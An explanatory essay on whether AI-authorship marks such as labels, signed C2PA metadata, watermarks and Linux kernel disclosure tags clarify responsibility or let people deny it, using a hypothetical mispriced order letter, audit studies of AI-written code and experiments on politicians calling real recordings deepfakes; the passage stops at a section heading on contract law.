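# Does Marking AI Authorship Clarify Responsibility or Let People Escape It?

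## What does an AI-authorship mark say, and what would it mean to escape responsibility?

An AI-authorship mark is any statement, attached to a work or embedded in it, that an artificial intelligence (AI) produced the work or helped to produce it. It can be a caption under a picture that reads "AI-generated", or a pattern in the picture's pixels that only a detector can find. Marks now appear on many kinds of work, such as news articles, computer code, photographs and business letters. Supporters want them partly out of honesty towards readers and partly so that someone can trace what went wrong if the work turns out to be wrong. Critics worry that the person who used the AI will cite the mark to avoid responsibility for the work.

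Both camps talk about responsibility, but the word covers several things that no longer go together once a machine does the drafting. AI-authorship marks also differ considerably.

### Kinds of mark

A visible label is a mark that people can see or hear without special tools, such as a caption, a spoken notice or an icon. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an optional icon in three versions. The code is a voluntary guide to EU labelling duties that have applied since August 2026.

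Other marks are machine-readable. A watermark is a faint pattern that the AI system adds to the pixels, sound or choice of words as it generates them, for a matching detector to find later. Signed metadata is information that accompanies a file under a digital signature, so that software can detect tampering. A widely known standard from C2PA, an industry coalition, defines a "manifest" as a set of digitally signed statements about where a file came from. In the example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a camera writes the manifest for a photograph, including details of the camera and cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) that tie the manifest to that picture.

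Programmers can mark AI use with a line in the record of a software change. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried this publicly. The original version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, told contributors to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" that named the AI tool and the model version. By September 2026, the documentation called for only the word "LLM", short for large language model. In October, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), leading kernel developers agreed to drop the line.

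The Linux kernel project still asks for a disclosure in prose. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests that contributors state which tools they used, what prompts they gave, which portions the tool affected and how they tested the result.

### A letter with the wrong price

Suppose a manager at a pump manufacturer asks an AI system to draft a letter ordering 2,000 valves from a supplier. The two firms have been discussing a price of €14 a valve, but the draft gives it as €41. The manager signs the letter and sends it with the words "Drafted with AI assistance" at the bottom. The supplier ships the valves and invoices the firm for €41 each, so the error adds €54,000 to the bill.

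Someone now asks who is responsible for the letter. That could mean at least four things:

1. *What produced the words?* An AI system, working from whatever the manager typed.
2. *Who checked them?* Perhaps the manager read every line. Perhaps she glanced at the greeting, or a colleague compared the price with the supplier's quotation and missed the swapped digits.
3. *Who adopted them?* Adoption means making a text one's own in law by signing it or otherwise accepting it, whoever wrote it. Here the manager signed.
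4. *Who bears the loss?* The pump firm, the supplier, the manager, the AI company or an insurer, depending on the contracts and the law.

The line at the foot of the letter answers only the question of what produced the words. To see this, keep the line and change the story. Let the manager check the price three times, or not at all. Let her sign, or let the software send the letter overnight while she sleeps. Let the contract put the cost of pricing errors on the buyer, or on the seller. "Drafted with AI assistance" is true in every version. (A court might give the line some weight in deciding who pays, say because it put the supplier on notice. But the court would have to decide that; nobody could read the answer off the letter.)

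The mark reveals little even about how the text was produced. The €41 may have come from a model that swapped two digits, from an old price list in the firm's files, or from the manager herself, who typed 41 in her instructions. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the prompt, which a written disclosure might include but a caption or an icon would not. When Corbet (2026) circulated the shorter tag for comment, the kernel developer Konstantin Ryabitsev proposed one that also lists what the AI did, such as design, code generation or tests. That would narrow the search but wouldn't show whether anyone had looked at the result.

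The kernel's written disclosure goes further because contributors are also asked about testing. A contributor who describes the tests begins to answer who checked the work, which a statement that an AI helped would not do on its own.

Signed metadata is easy to misread because "signed" suggests that a person has taken responsibility for the work. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that in C2PA's system the signature normally belongs to the company whose software or hardware made the record. The group designed an add-on that lets a person prove control over a digital identity and document their own role in making the file. Without such an add-on, a valid signature on the valve letter would show that a particular vendor's tool had attested to the file's history, but not that the manager had approved the price.

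The manager's own signature supplies a sign-off, which is a named person's recorded statement that they approve a work and answer for it. The Linux kernel kept its AI mark and its sign-off on separate lines. The kernel's current documentation bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, the project's standard statement about a contributor's right to submit the code. The human has to review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility" for the contribution. When the developers moved to abolish the AI line, they left this duty unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). So a project can drop its standard record of what produced the code and keep its record of who answers for it. Critics of marks worry about the reverse, where a project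 records what produced the code but not who answers for it.

### What "responsible" means

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He insisted that the storms were responsible for the wreck. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and a court held him responsible for the deaths. *Hart on Responsibility* gives Hart's names for these senses, in order: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility.

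Causal responsibility is the simplest of these. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) gives the example of a storm, which can be responsible for a flood without being to blame for it. If the model swapped the digits, it is causally responsible for the €41 in the same way. So is the manager, because the letter would have stayed in a drafts folder if she had not sent it.

Role responsibility comes with a job and exists before anything goes wrong. If the manager's job is to place correct orders, she was responsible for getting the price right whether she wrote the letter, dictated it or had an AI draft it. Much of the dispute about marks depends on this kind of responsibility, because showing that an error began elsewhere does little to excuse a person who had a clear duty to check.

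A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fair to blame or praise her for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of her action. She must also have been free to act otherwise. A manager who could have caught the wrong price by reading one page meets all three conditions. It is harder to blame a manager whose employer has set the software to send four hundred letters a night without showing them to her, though one would then ask who chose that arrangement.

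Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty. It can fall on people nobody blames. The pump firm, for example, might owe the supplier €82,000 for the valves even if every employee had behaved sensibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must compensate leaves out other valuable things. One of them is answerability, the duty to come forward and explain what happened. The supplier may want that explanation from the manager even after the money is settled.

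Capacity, the remaining sense of responsibility in Hart's story, covers the abilities an agent needs before anyone can sensibly hold it responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have these abilities. But the language model that drafted the letter has no money to pay with and no job to lose, so shifting blame from the manager to the model serves no practical purpose.

### Three denials

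To repudiate a work is to deny responsibility for it. When AI may have been involved, people can do this in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

In a denial of origin, a person claims, "I did not say or make this; an AI did." The manager might tell the supplier that the letter is a fake generated by a stranger in her name. To test that, the supplier would check where the letter came from, for instance whether it was sent from her account.

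In a denial of adoption, the manager says, "An AI wrote this for me, but I never approved it." She admits that she asked for a draft but claims that it went out before she had accepted it. Proof that an AI wrote every word would not help the supplier, since she has already conceded that. He needs a signature, a log of who pressed "send", or evidence that she had let the software send letters on her behalf.

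When the manager denies fault, she also admits that she signed: "I approved it, but the error was the AI's." She may be right about where the €41 came from. Whether that excuses her depends on her role and on what she could have noticed, and a mark doesn't show either.

Some denials are true. If a stranger did forge the letter, the manager should not be held responsible, and clearing her is not an escape. In the dispute about marks, someone escapes responsibility when they ought to answer for a work but make one of these denials, and the people judging them accept it. Those people may be judges, employers, customers or the general public, and they may reach different verdicts. A manager might lose in court but keep her reputation because everyone at the firm blames the software.

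### The two cases

The case for marks rests on audit, meaning a later inquiry into how people and machines made a work, who checked it and where an error entered. An auditor who knows that an AI drafted the valve letter can ask for the prompt and, more usefully, check the prices in every other letter the same system drafted, instead of looking for a careless typist. The mark works like a batch number on a medicine. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two such reasons for naming the model in each change. If a court ruled against a model on copyright, developers could find the code it might have tainted, and if a model turned out to be prone to a certain security flaw, they could find the places to search. He would not guess whether either use would ever come up. Marks may also help before anything goes wrong. In the mailing-list debate of July 2026, Greg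 Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, defended the tag as already useful for many of the changes he handled, although Linuxiac reported that he had come round to removing it by October. Without marks, contributors can deny using AI, as a developer complained in another message on the kernel list, and reviewers have no definite proof. On this view marks make excuses harder, because an auditor can test "the AI did it" against a record made before anyone needed an excuse.

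The opposing case is that marks invite people to disown responsibility for their work. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited for newer systems in 2022. So many people contribute to a computer system that no one person seems to be at fault, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. The first barrier was already severe without AI. After the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients, investigators cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found it hard to blame any single person. A mark adds the AI to the list of contributors, and the AI is easy to blame because it cannot object. The mark also gives the user a written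 excuse in advance. A manager who expects readers to blame the AI for mistakes has less reason to read a letter before she signs it, so the mark could also make errors more likely.

A small episode from September 2026 gives both sides some support. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test release of the kernel. Constantin (2026) reported in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that he was mostly joking, but she also pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could have been used to test whether AI was the cause.

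Both cases may be wrong, and marks may do very little. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, made a similar argument in a July proposal that Laurent Pinchart (2026) quoted and answered. Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information at all. Both cases could also be right, because the audit case is mostly about what produced the words, while the repudiation case is about who adopted them and who takes the blame. The same mark could therefore help an investigator and weaken a signer's sense of duty.

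The strongest evidence for the audit case would be actual inquiries in which a mark led someone to the source of an error they would otherwise have missed or found much later. The case also depends on most AI-made work carrying marks that survive copying and editing. It would be weaker if investigators who had the marks still needed other records to learn anything.

Court rulings could support the repudiation case if judges accepted AI authorship as a reason to release people from texts they had signed. Experiments could support it if observers blamed a person less after learning of the AI, or if people checked their work less carefully when they knew it would carry a mark. But observers might go easier on the manager because an AI drafted the letter, which any decent investigation would have revealed without the mark. That would be an effect of using AI rather than of marking it. To isolate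 the mark's effect, researchers would have to compare responses to the same AI-drafted letter with and without the line at its foot. To find out whether a sign-off solves the problem, they would also have to vary whether the manager signed the letter.

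## What can an audit learn from the marks?

Suppose the pump firm hires an auditor to find out how €41 got into the valve letter. The auditor will want to know which tool drafted the letter, which version it was, when it ran, what prompt it received, who, if anyone, reviewed the draft, and who approved it. Machine-readable marks look like good evidence because software usually writes them before anyone has a reason to shift the blame, but most of them record only the first few of these facts.

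### What a signed record contains

Say the AI tool exported the letter as a PDF with a C2PA record, whose statements are called assertions. For a newly generated file, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) requires at least the time of creation, the software that made the file, and a code for the type of source (here, content that a trained model produced). Another assertion holds a hash of the file. The tool lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key.

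The supplier's software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone had changed €41 to €14 in the PDF, the hash would no longer match. A successful check shows that the record belongs to this file, that nobody has altered either since the signing, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. As C2PA points out, it doesn't show that the statements in the record are true, and a letter that already had the wrong price when it was signed would still pass.

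The signature normally comes from the tool, not the manager, so the auditor also has to check which statements it confirms and which it only covers against tampering. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* separates "created" assertions, which the signer makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which the signer includes from elsewhere without vouching for them. If the firm's document system had passed along a note that a colleague had checked the price, the tool's signature would make later changes to the note detectable but would not confirm that the colleague had checked the price.

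A tool can also use optional fields to name the underlying model, store the prompt, and record which passages the AI wrote, such as paragraphs 3 to 5 of a report. The auditor probably wants the prompt most, but many firms will have good reasons to leave it out. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, and C2PA advises developers to get the prompt author's consent before embedding one.

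Another optional field gives the level of human oversight. In C2PA's example its value is "prompt_guided", which describes how a person steered the generation but not whether anyone checked the result. If the manager corrects a sentence in a compatible editor, the editing history can show that a human edited the file at 10:01, but not which human. If she reads every line and changes nothing, the history is the same as if she had never read the file.

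A person's name enters the record only through an extension such as the identity add-on. Its designers, the Creator Assertions Working Group, said in a 2024 draft that readers should generally take a signature made with it to mean that the person authorised the work or took an active part in producing it. The difference matters to an auditor looking for whoever approved the price, because a trainee who typed the prompt also took an active part in producing the letter.

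### Watermarks and logs

Metadata disappears when someone pastes the letter into the body of an email, because plain text cannot store it. A watermark can survive pasting because it is in the choice of words. Under the European Commission's code of practice, signatories are therefore expected to use both on files that can hold metadata, but may use a watermark alone on plain text.

An auditor mainly learns from a watermark whether a particular provider's system generated or altered the content. A provider could encode more, but the code does not require it. Detection also has an error rate, which is higher for short texts. When the experts who drafted the code finished it in June 2026, they judged that the best techniques could watermark text as short as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, with "at least a basic level of reliability". The code exempts anything shorter, which could easily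 include an order for 2,000 valves.

The code allows providers to restrict detection tools for plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can mislead. Its examples of such experts include regulators, journalists and researchers but not company auditors, though the list is open-ended. An auditor who gets access can ask for a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the text he submitted, to prove later what he tested.

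A provider can also keep a log of what its system generated, so that someone with a suspicious text can look it up. This could identify even a two-line letter, at least if nobody had reworded it. Under the code, however, logging is optional and covers only outputs. Users control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data, and the code creates no general commitment to retain prompts. So the log might confirm that the system wrote "€41" without showing whether it had copied the manager's typing error. The pump firm could save its employees' prompts itself.

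The table sets the auditor's list against the three kinds of evidence.

| What the auditor needs | C2PA record | Watermark | Provider's log under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Required for new AI content | Usually the provider's system | The provider's system |
| Version | Software version in C2PA's examples; model name optional | Only if the provider encodes it | Not required |
| Time | Required for new AI content | Only if the provider encodes it | Not required |
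| Prompt | Optional | No | No |
| Reviewer | Only through an extension | No | No |
| Approver | Only through an extension | No | No |

Even the top rows of the C2PA column go beyond what the EU code requires. Signatories must record in the metadata whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, sign that information, and time-stamp it if the system has the time available. The code only encourages them to add the names of the system and the company and the time of generation, and it leaves the model version optional.

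### Whose name the EU rules ask for

The blanks in the bottom rows are partly deliberate. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty to mark content focuses on how the content came about, "not on who created the content". For data-protection reasons, providers should not process information about the creator to mark content, and they do not have to keep a full history of the content's origin and changes.

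The guidelines, which are not binding, also exempt source code, because it is meant for computers to execute. They exempt some technical output, such as engineering designs, if only a limited group of professionals will see it and it will stay inside the company. These exemptions make sense in a law meant mainly to keep the public from being deceived, but they cover work that an auditor would want to trace, such as a faulty engineering design.

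The same guidelines take a different approach to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. The European Commission wants providers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, partly because transparency is needed about the "accountability for the consequences of their actions".

Whether the agent rule applies to the valve letter depends on how the letter was sent. If an agent sent it overnight, the supplier's clerk should have learned that an AI was writing and that it acted for the pump firm. That is more useful to the supplier than any watermark, because it names a party to pursue about the order. If the manager properly reviewed the draft and sent it herself, the rule does not apply, because the clerk was dealing with her.

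Anyone can type "on behalf of the pump firm" at the foot of an email, so the disclosure is more useful if the recipient can verify it. The guidelines suggest using the EU Digital Identity Wallets, which hold official electronic credentials, and the proposed European Business Wallets. A wallet could store attestations of an agent's identity and authority, so the supplier could check that the pump firm had authorised this agent to place orders. Such an identifier would help counter a denial of origin and make a denial of adoption harder to sustain, but it wouldn't show that any person had read the price.

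### Tracing defects in code

Researchers have used marks most in software, although EU law exempts source code. Programmers record their work in a system called Git, which stores each change as a "commit" with an author, a time and a message. Many AI coding tools put their own names in one of these fields.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used such marks to find 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 public projects. They ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a new problem to the commit only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Most problems (89.3%) made the code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

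The marks proved accurate when two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 commits by hand. The two confirmed the AI attribution in 99 and could not check the last because the project had gone offline.

In one of their cases, Devin, an AI coding agent, wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash when it reached that line. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it. An automated checker can find this kind of error without a record of who wrote the code, and Git's ordinary history shows which commit introduced it, so the mark added only the name of the tool.

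That name helps someone look for similar errors elsewhere. Liu and colleagues counted 23,856 undefined variables or references across the AI commits, so a project that had found one could sensibly check its other AI commits for more. Supporters of marks want to use them this way, like batch numbers, and the study suggests it can work. It's less clear that marks can show which tools to avoid, because the researchers warn that differences between tools may come from how and where people use them.

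Marks can also help an auditor find out who checked the work when combined with review records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) per quarter. Each project's records show who formally reviewed them. About 80% of the requests without signs of AI use had a review by a human other than the author. For requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell below 30%. An auditor with only the review records could not have seen that human review was least common in the most automated group.

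### The work that carries no mark

All of this depends on the marks being there. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI tools. In one snapshot, they found 850,157 commits that they could link to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching for the agent's own account, the method most earlier studies relied on, would have found 3.3% of them. OpenAI's Codex was even harder to detect. It had opened 814,522 pull requests in another research dataset but left traces in only 843 commits, because projects often merge a pull request in a way that erases the agent's name. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that contributors may also stop an agent from signing commits but keep using it, in which case researchers will count the code as human-written.

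Missing marks do the most damage when they are concentrated in a particular kind of work. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 reports, 400 of them drafted by AI. Employees mark 280 of the AI reports and leave 120 unmarked. The employees in the greatest hurry may neither check their drafts nor mark them.

| Reports | Number | Defect rate | Defective reports (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted, marked | 280 | 2% | 5.6 |
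| AI-drafted, unmarked | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Human-written | 600 | 3% | 18 |

An auditor who has only the marks can compare only marked reports with unmarked ones. The marked reports have a defect rate of 2%, while 30 of the 720 unmarked reports are defective, or about 4.2%. He concludes that AI cuts the defect rate by about half. In fact, 17.6 of all 400 AI reports are defective, or 4.4%, compared with 3% of the human ones, so the AI reports are almost one and a half times as likely to be defective.

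Two errors produce this result. The marked reports are the better AI reports, so they make the AI look better than it is. The worst AI reports are unmarked and get counted as human work, which raises the apparent human rate from 3% to 4.2%.

Compare this with what happens if employees forget the mark at random. The marked pile would then have the true AI rate of 4.4%, and the unmarked pile would have about 3.2%. The auditor would slightly underestimate the difference but would get the ranking right. So incomplete marking by itself only blurs the comparison, while selective marking can reverse it. (It can also reverse it the other way. If people leave the mark off drafts that they have thoroughly checked and rewritten, the marked pile will make AI look worse than it is.)

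Selective marking also misleads an auditor about individual reports. Of the 30 defective reports without a mark, 12 were drafted by an AI. If the auditor assumes that a person drafted every unmarked report, he will wrongly blame a human draft in 40% of these cases.

The same problem affects studies that compare AI code with human code. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. Another agent, OpenHands, did worse than humans (1.38% against 1.03%). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly fewer bug-inducing commits in agents' pull requests than in human ones. In a study of one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a bug fix by the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely in the week after an AI-labelled pull request than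 after other requests. But a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely, so these authors seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

These differences are small, and any AI code without a mark would be counted in the comparison group. Selection may be milder in software than in the invented firm, since coding tools often add the mark automatically and it stays unless a contributor switches it off. But the marks alone can't show how mild it is.

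Even if the auditor in the example learned how many reports the AI drafted, he still couldn't tell whether the AI or the humans had the lower defect rate. Suppose the firm's bills from its AI provider show that the true number is 400. If none of the 30 defects in unmarked reports came from the AI, its defect rate would be 5.6 out of 400, or 1.4%, and the human rate would be 5%. If all 30 did, the AI's rate would be 8.9% and the human rate would be zero.

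To find out, he has to establish where some of the unmarked reports came from. If the provider kept a log, he could look up all 30 defective ones and find that the AI had drafted 12 of them. He could then look up a random sample of the other unmarked reports to estimate how many the AI had drafted in all, which would bring him close to the true rate of 4.4%. The EU code lets providers decide whether to keep such a log.

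## Can people use the possibility of AI authorship to deny their own words?

Suppose the pump firm's manager had agreed to €41 a valve on the phone, and the supplier had recorded the call. Twenty years ago she could hardly have claimed that the voice was not hers. Now she can say that someone made the recording with AI, which is a denial of origin, and the supplier can't rule that out just by listening.

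In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. A liar could also make a fake that contradicts the accusation, but Chesney and Citron thought this risky because someone might expose it. Calling the real recording a fake is easier, and it works better the more people know about deepfakes, so public warnings also help liars caught on genuine recordings.

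### Experiments with politicians

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a text version. Most then saw a reply the researchers had invented. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another accused the politician's opponents of spreading falsehoods. Finally, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

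Both replies worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the experiments compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

The replies mostly failed against video. Support rose in only one of the four video tests, by 0.14 standard deviations. That was the November 2022 test, in which the politician blamed opponents.

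Denial may have worked better for text than for video partly because the replies were worded differently. Politicians facing a video called it a deepfake, while those facing text only denied the story, without claiming that anyone had made a fake. Schiff and colleagues point out that the plain denial may be easier to believe. Participants in the text groups also read a report of what a politician had said, not a letter or post in the politician's own name. The video denials are therefore the study's closest test of claiming "an AI made this," and they gained the politicians little.

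It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of participants who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Three other experiments, with a vaguer question, found no significant change in belief, although support generally rose, perhaps because some voters like a politician who fights back.

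Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that video had become easier to deny. For *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants in the study, run in early 2024, then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip.

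That is a big gap, but every participant read a reply, so it could mean that the lie helped or that the apology hurt by confirming the accusation. The researchers estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap came from people believing the clip was fake. The result is therefore compatible with the American finding that calling a video a deepfake gains a politician little over saying nothing. Both teams collected their data some time ago, though, and viewers may now be quicker to doubt a video.

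### Public figures who blamed AI

On September 2, 2025, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs White House window. Trump said it was "probably AI-generated". Hours earlier, a White House official had told Time that the images showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, according to *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025). Trump may simply have been wrong, since he insisted that the windows don't open. But he then told reporters, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

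The Associated Press quoted that remark in an analysis, *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, available from AM 920 The Answer. The analysis also describes a 2023 advertisement by the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes Trump, which showed footage of him stumbling over words. Trump accused the group of using AI to make him look bad, which the group denied.

A similar denial failed in Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him and two others was AI-made, but investigations showed it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% believed it. Many people argued that no AI of the time could have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. One wrote that people should be able to stand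 by what they say. The most-liked replies aren't a fair sample of the public, and arguments based on what AI can't produce get weaker as AI improves.

### What a mark adds

In the White House case an official had already explained the video, and in Sudan investigators had to examine the recording. A mark could sometimes settle such a dispute faster. The most useful mark for an accuser is a digital signature that a camera or phone adds as it records. If the supplier's phone had signed the recording of the call, he could show that this phone made it at a certain time and that nobody had altered it since. That wouldn't prove the voice was the manager's, but it would rule out the possibility that somebody fabricated the file later.

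Chesney and Citron expected such systems to be of limited use until one became common enough for the big platforms to build it in and require it for posting. Recordings that embarrass people are also the most likely to lack a signed record. An employee who secretly films a boss may have a phone too old to create one, or may remove the record for fear of being identified.

Once most cameras sign their recordings, a missing signature starts to look suspicious, which helps a liar deny a real recording that is unsigned. AI marks have the opposite effect, because the more reliably AI tools mark what they produce, the more an unmarked recording looks genuine. The law encourages people to expect marks on fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU now requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with an exception for evidently artistic or satirical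 work.

An invented example shows how much the two habits can differ. Of 100 damaging recordings, 90 are genuine and 10 are AI fakes.

| Marks in use | Recordings left without a mark | Share of those that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 genuine, 10 fake | 10% |
| AI tools mark 8 of the fakes | 90 genuine, 2 fake | About 2% |
| AI tools mark 2 of the fakes | 90 genuine, 8 fake | About 8% |
| Cameras sign 63 of the genuine recordings | 27 genuine, 10 fake | 27% |

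When a genuine recording of a politician has no mark, "it's a fake" is a poor excuse if AI tools mark most fakes, but a fairly good one if cameras sign most genuine recordings. For political fakes, the case where AI tools mark only 2 of the 10 is probably more realistic than the one where they mark 8, because people who want to deceive will avoid marks if they can. But viewers may assume that AI tools mark nearly all fakes, and would then take an unmarked fake for real and disbelieve an innocent person who denies it.

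That mistake can be harmful. In an experiment with 2,085 people, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos of a scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Even a mark that exposes the fake may not repair all the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which such videos reduced support for candidates among viewers who suspected the videos were fake.

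Readers can form the same habit with text. *Trump says the video of garbage bags...* (Smith, 2025), Fortune's article about Trump's remark, ends with a notice that the magazine used generative AI for an initial draft and that an editor verified the information. People who get used to such notices may assume that a human wrote any article without one, even if the publisher doesn't label its work consistently.

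### False marks and lost marks

A false AI mark on a genuine recording gives a liar apparent evidence that the recording is fake. A politician's supporters could repost the recording with the caption "AI-generated", and people who saw only that copy would have no reason to look for the original. An accurate mark can also mislead. If a journalist uses an AI tool to remove background noise from the recording, the file may carry a record of AI editing, which the politician can then present as proof of fabrication.

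Even small cues may be enough to raise doubts. In an experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), visual distortion sharply reduced the credibility of a real video's message, although the content was the same. The experiment used only one video in each condition and tested distortion rather than AI labels, so a false label might have a larger or smaller effect.

How much a mark proves depends on how easily people can remove or imitate it. Anyone can add or remove a caption. Signed metadata is easy to lose but hard to forge as long as the signer keeps the key secret. A watermark is harder to lose, though heavy editing can weaken it and a determined person may be able to remove or imitate it. Investigators can therefore usually learn more from finding a signed record or a watermark than from finding nothing.

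In two fact-checks from autumn 2026, it took more work to show that a video was real than to show that one was AI-generated. For Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark, which was strong evidence that the video came from OpenAI's tools. For Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026), the fact-checkers traced the actor's remarks to a podcast from the summer of 2025 and ran the footage through six AI-detection tools.

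Nobody can check a mark if the person making the denial won't say which recording they mean. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not identify the images. He may have been right about some of them, but such a general claim also casts doubt on genuine footage of the riots.

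### Would they deny it anyway?

An obvious objection is that people denied their own words long before AI marks existed. In 2017, as Schiff and colleagues recount, an American mayor named Jim Fouts called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. One of the team's experiments also suggests that the modern excuse adds little to the old one. Politicians who claimed misinformation won more support than those who apologised, by 0.10 standard deviations. But their lead over politicians who flatly denied the story was only 0.06, which could easily be chance. (Flat denials may themselves work better now that everyone has heard of fakes. The experiment couldn't test that.)

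The objection is right that marks don't create this kind of denial, but they could affect how well it works. In another of the experiments, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support, although that gain was small. A signed record would give fact-checkers better evidence and could let them publish sooner.

Each "AI-generated" label might also help liars a little by reminding people how common AI-made material is, since Chesney and Citron argue that the dividend grows with public awareness. The evidence for this is thin. Neither the American nor the German team tested AI marks. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and blaming opponents began to work as a defense against video. But the later experiment also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants,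 so greater awareness may not explain why the defense began to work.

On balance, a record signed at capture helps an accuser most. A liar gains most from a false or misread AI label, but with text even an accurate AI mark can help, because people now use AI to write their own letters. An AI-generated video of the manager agreeing to €41 is good evidence that she never agreed, but even if an AI generated the valve letter, she may have asked for it, signed it and sent it. She could show the supplier a positive watermark test to support her story about a stranger, but the test would also be positive if she were lying. The supplier would do better to find out who accepted the 2,000 valves when they arrived.

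## When does the law treat a text as yours if you did not write it?

Suppose the supplier has traced the valve letter to the manager's own account, so she can no longer blame a stranger. She then denies adopting the letter, saying that an AI wrote it for her and she never approved it. Courts dealt with this kind of denial long before AI, because clerks, brokers and secretaries wrote letters for other people. Courts look at whether she signed or authorised the letter, and care very little about who composed it.

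The rules that follow are mostly American and English, so we assume that American or English law governs the order, even though the price is in euros. The manager signs on behalf of the pump firm, so if the letter is binding, the firm normally owes the money, not the manager.

### Signed after reading

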